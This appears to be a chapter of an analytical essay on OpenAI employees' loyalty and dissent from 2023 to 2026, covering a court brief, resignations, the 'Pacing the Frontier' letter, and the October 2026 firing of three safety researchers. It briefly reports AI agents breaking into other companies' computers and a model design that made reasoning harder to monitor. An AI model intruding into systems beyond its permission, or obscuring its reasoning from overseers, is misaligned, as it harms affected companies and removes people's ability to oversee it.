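In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Rosie Campbell, submitted a brief in Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI was planning a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control of the business. The former employees argued that this would violate the mission, and that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control as a selling point when recruiting. If they were right about the recruiting, the company had benefited for years from a promise it now wanted to drop.

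Campbell signed the 2023 staff letter to keep OpenAI together. Less than eighteen months later, she asked a court to limit what OpenAI could do. Her two actions are consistent if she cared about the mission throughout but changed her mind about whether the company's collapse or its freedom from control was the greater threat.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the legal power to object. The former employees probably strengthened the case against the plan, but they could not have blocked it themselves.

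### What resignations achieve

Resigning is good evidence of sincerity, but it leaves the lab with one fewer critic. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left. He described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what was fit to publish. Hirschman would have expected this after so many critics had left.

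At least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published a two-page, footnoted letter warning that "the world is in peril". One of the others explained her departure in the *New York Times*. Such statements attract attention for a few days, but the lab can replace the person who left.

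Companies can also move safety staff around without losing them. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI transferred all seven members of a team it had created in 2024 to promote its mission, and that the team's leader became "chief futurist". In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding that team and said that experts in each area now reported to the head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Spreading safety staff across a company may give them more influence on its products. But Bergemann and Aven found that people in close teams were more willing to report wrongdoing elsewhere, and a reorganisation can break up such a team.

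Coxon's resignation seems to have had more effect than most. A company can dismiss a departing critic as one unhappy employee, but this is harder when people who still lead its safety work agree with him. Altman made his promise about independent evaluators on 12 September, within a week of Coxon's post. But AI models had also broken into real companies' systems that summer, and both labs would have been under pressure even if he had not resigned.

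### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Nolan puts the number at more than 1,300, probably because people kept signing. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signers from OpenAI.

The signers had more to lose than the signers of the 2023 letter, which protected a share sale. A slower pace could reduce the value of their shares just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Their letter is therefore better evidence of concern for outsiders.

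Even so, they chose the kind of slowdown that would hurt a lab least. If every lab slows at once, each keeps its place, whereas a lab that slowed alone would lose customers and researchers to the others. There are good reasons to prefer a joint slowdown, because a careful lab that stops by itself may let a careless one take the lead. But someone devoted only to her company could happily sign a letter that asked all its competitors to slow down too, so her signature is weaker evidence about her loyalty than a request that her own lab slow down first.

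Executives moved towards the signers' position over the next few months. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him. In November Amodei proposed legislation that included a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, though he still opposed a general pause.

The labs' actions were more mixed. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents, partly in response to the employees' letter. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, a month after the letter, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. In early November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, published a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own model development.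 NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the speed-up as significant. The employees had helped make it respectable for a chief executive to support slowing down, but there is little sign that they had slowed AI development overall.

### The firings of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate one of the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the case independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang, a programme manager, had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular.

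The dismissals followed a suspected leak. On 1 September *The Information* published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that OpenAI tried to find the source. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

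OpenAI reportedly found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had worked with METR on the investigation. They might have used disappearing messages to hide leaks, or only out of ordinary caution. Sutskever had taken the same precaution with his 2023 memo about Altman.

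Each of the three gave a different account of why they were fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without putting anything in writing, that it was over how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), he said a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

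Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting, and said she had asked IT to remove that access when she no longer needed it. Korbak and colleagues write in their joint letter that the executive's inbox appeared alongside her own on her screen, and that she clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

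OpenAI's account is firm but much less detailed. The company said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It has not said publicly which information they mishandled.

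The two accounts could both be true. If a researcher shared something confidential because he thought it would make AI safer, his employer could truthfully say that it dismissed him for breaking a rule, and he could truthfully say that he was dismissed for putting safety first. Much depends on whether the rule was clear at the time. Korbak and colleagues say the investigation was unprecedented and OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along. They also say that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents, consulted his managers, and believed senior people supported his work.

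The published evidence does not settle whether OpenAI or the three are right. If OpenAI is right, the three may have put their organisation's values above the rules, as the charity workers did, but if they are right, OpenAI got rid of people whose job was to notice danger early. An employer has a legitimate interest in keeping its secrets, and a lab that could not keep them would be dangerous because thieves could copy its most capable models. But OpenAI could have described the violations in general terms without revealing any secrets, which would have helped its remaining staff know what they were allowed to do.

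OpenAI had been through a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### A letter in the name of the mission

The three sent their letter to the groups responsible for safety and the mission at OpenAI, and published it on 8 October. They said they had acted in line with the mission throughout and were still "immensely proud" to have belonged to the team. That pride may still contain some of the vicarious selfishness Niebuhr described, but they used it to argue that the company should live up to its past.

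They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in independent evaluators, let its safety researchers work openly with outsiders, and keep its models possible to monitor, which people do partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out as they work. They wrote that no leading lab should adopt designs that made monitoring harder until there was a safe alternative. This request would require the greatest sacrifice, since Astra's design had reportedly improved performance.

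They ended by urging their former colleagues to hold the company to its mission, and added that "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Hundreds of employees had posted that sentence in November 2023 to support Altman against the board, and the three were now using it to defend employees against the company he ran.

An unnamed research leader at OpenAI told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company's next actions are more informative, since agreeing required nothing of it at that stage.

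OpenAI kept working with METR after the researchers were dismissed, though they had feared that their dismissal would give it an excuse to stop. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four embedded assessors on 16 November. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

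OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, which gave outsiders more access than they had before, but judged that it did not meet Altman's September pledge.

The restriction on conversations matters especially after the firings. According to Wang, the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next. An employee who fears this is unlikely to ask OpenAI for permission to tell an assessor what is wrong.

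On 29 October twenty House Democrats also took up the case, asking Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who shared safety information. According to Constantin, they also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the July incident, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The employees did what Niebuhr's critics hope for by noticing and reporting a danger to outsiders, but their managers went ahead anyway.

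### November 2023 and October 2026 compared

OpenAI's staff had much more success in restoring Altman than in persuading the company to be careful:

| | Staff letter, November 2023 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The three researchers, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who took part | 747 of about 770 OpenAI employees | More than 1,100 people from several labs, 394 from OpenAI | Three OpenAI safety staff |
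| Apparent loyalty | The company, its leader, colleagues, or none | The public purpose, and perhaps the company too | The public purpose, the company and colleagues |
| Personal cost | None in the end | Some risk to careers and shares | Their jobs |
| OpenAI's response | Altman back within two days | Support for a slowdown, partial pauses | Agreement with their advice, limited access for assessors |

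The proportion of staff who signed explains part of the difference. OpenAI had several thousand employees by 2026, so the 394 signers were perhaps a tenth of its staff or fewer, and a company can survive the anger of a tenth of its staff. The July signers may also have included people the company could hardly replace, but they did not threaten to leave.

The financial incentives also differed. In 2023 they favoured signing, but in 2026 a serious slowdown would have threatened both investors' and employees' returns. The mission therefore had to supply more of the motivation in 2026, and it motivated far fewer people.

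These numbers do not show that the July signers were more devoted to the mission than colleagues who did not sign. Some who held back may have cared just as much but thought that slowing down would help a less careful rival. Others may have been afraid to sign. A survey that measured devotion before the letter appeared would have helped test Niebuhr's claim, but an employee who expects to lose her job for speaking out might not answer it honestly.

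The three researchers come closer than anyone else in this history to the critical loyalty that Niebuhr thought was possible but rare. They praised OpenAI and also criticised it on behalf of outsiders, and if their account is true, OpenAI fired them for the criticism. After the firings, Wang called on employees to take a stand. Almost all employees had threatened to resign in 2023 over one executive's dismissal, but no comparable threat seems to have followed the dismissal of the three safety researchers.
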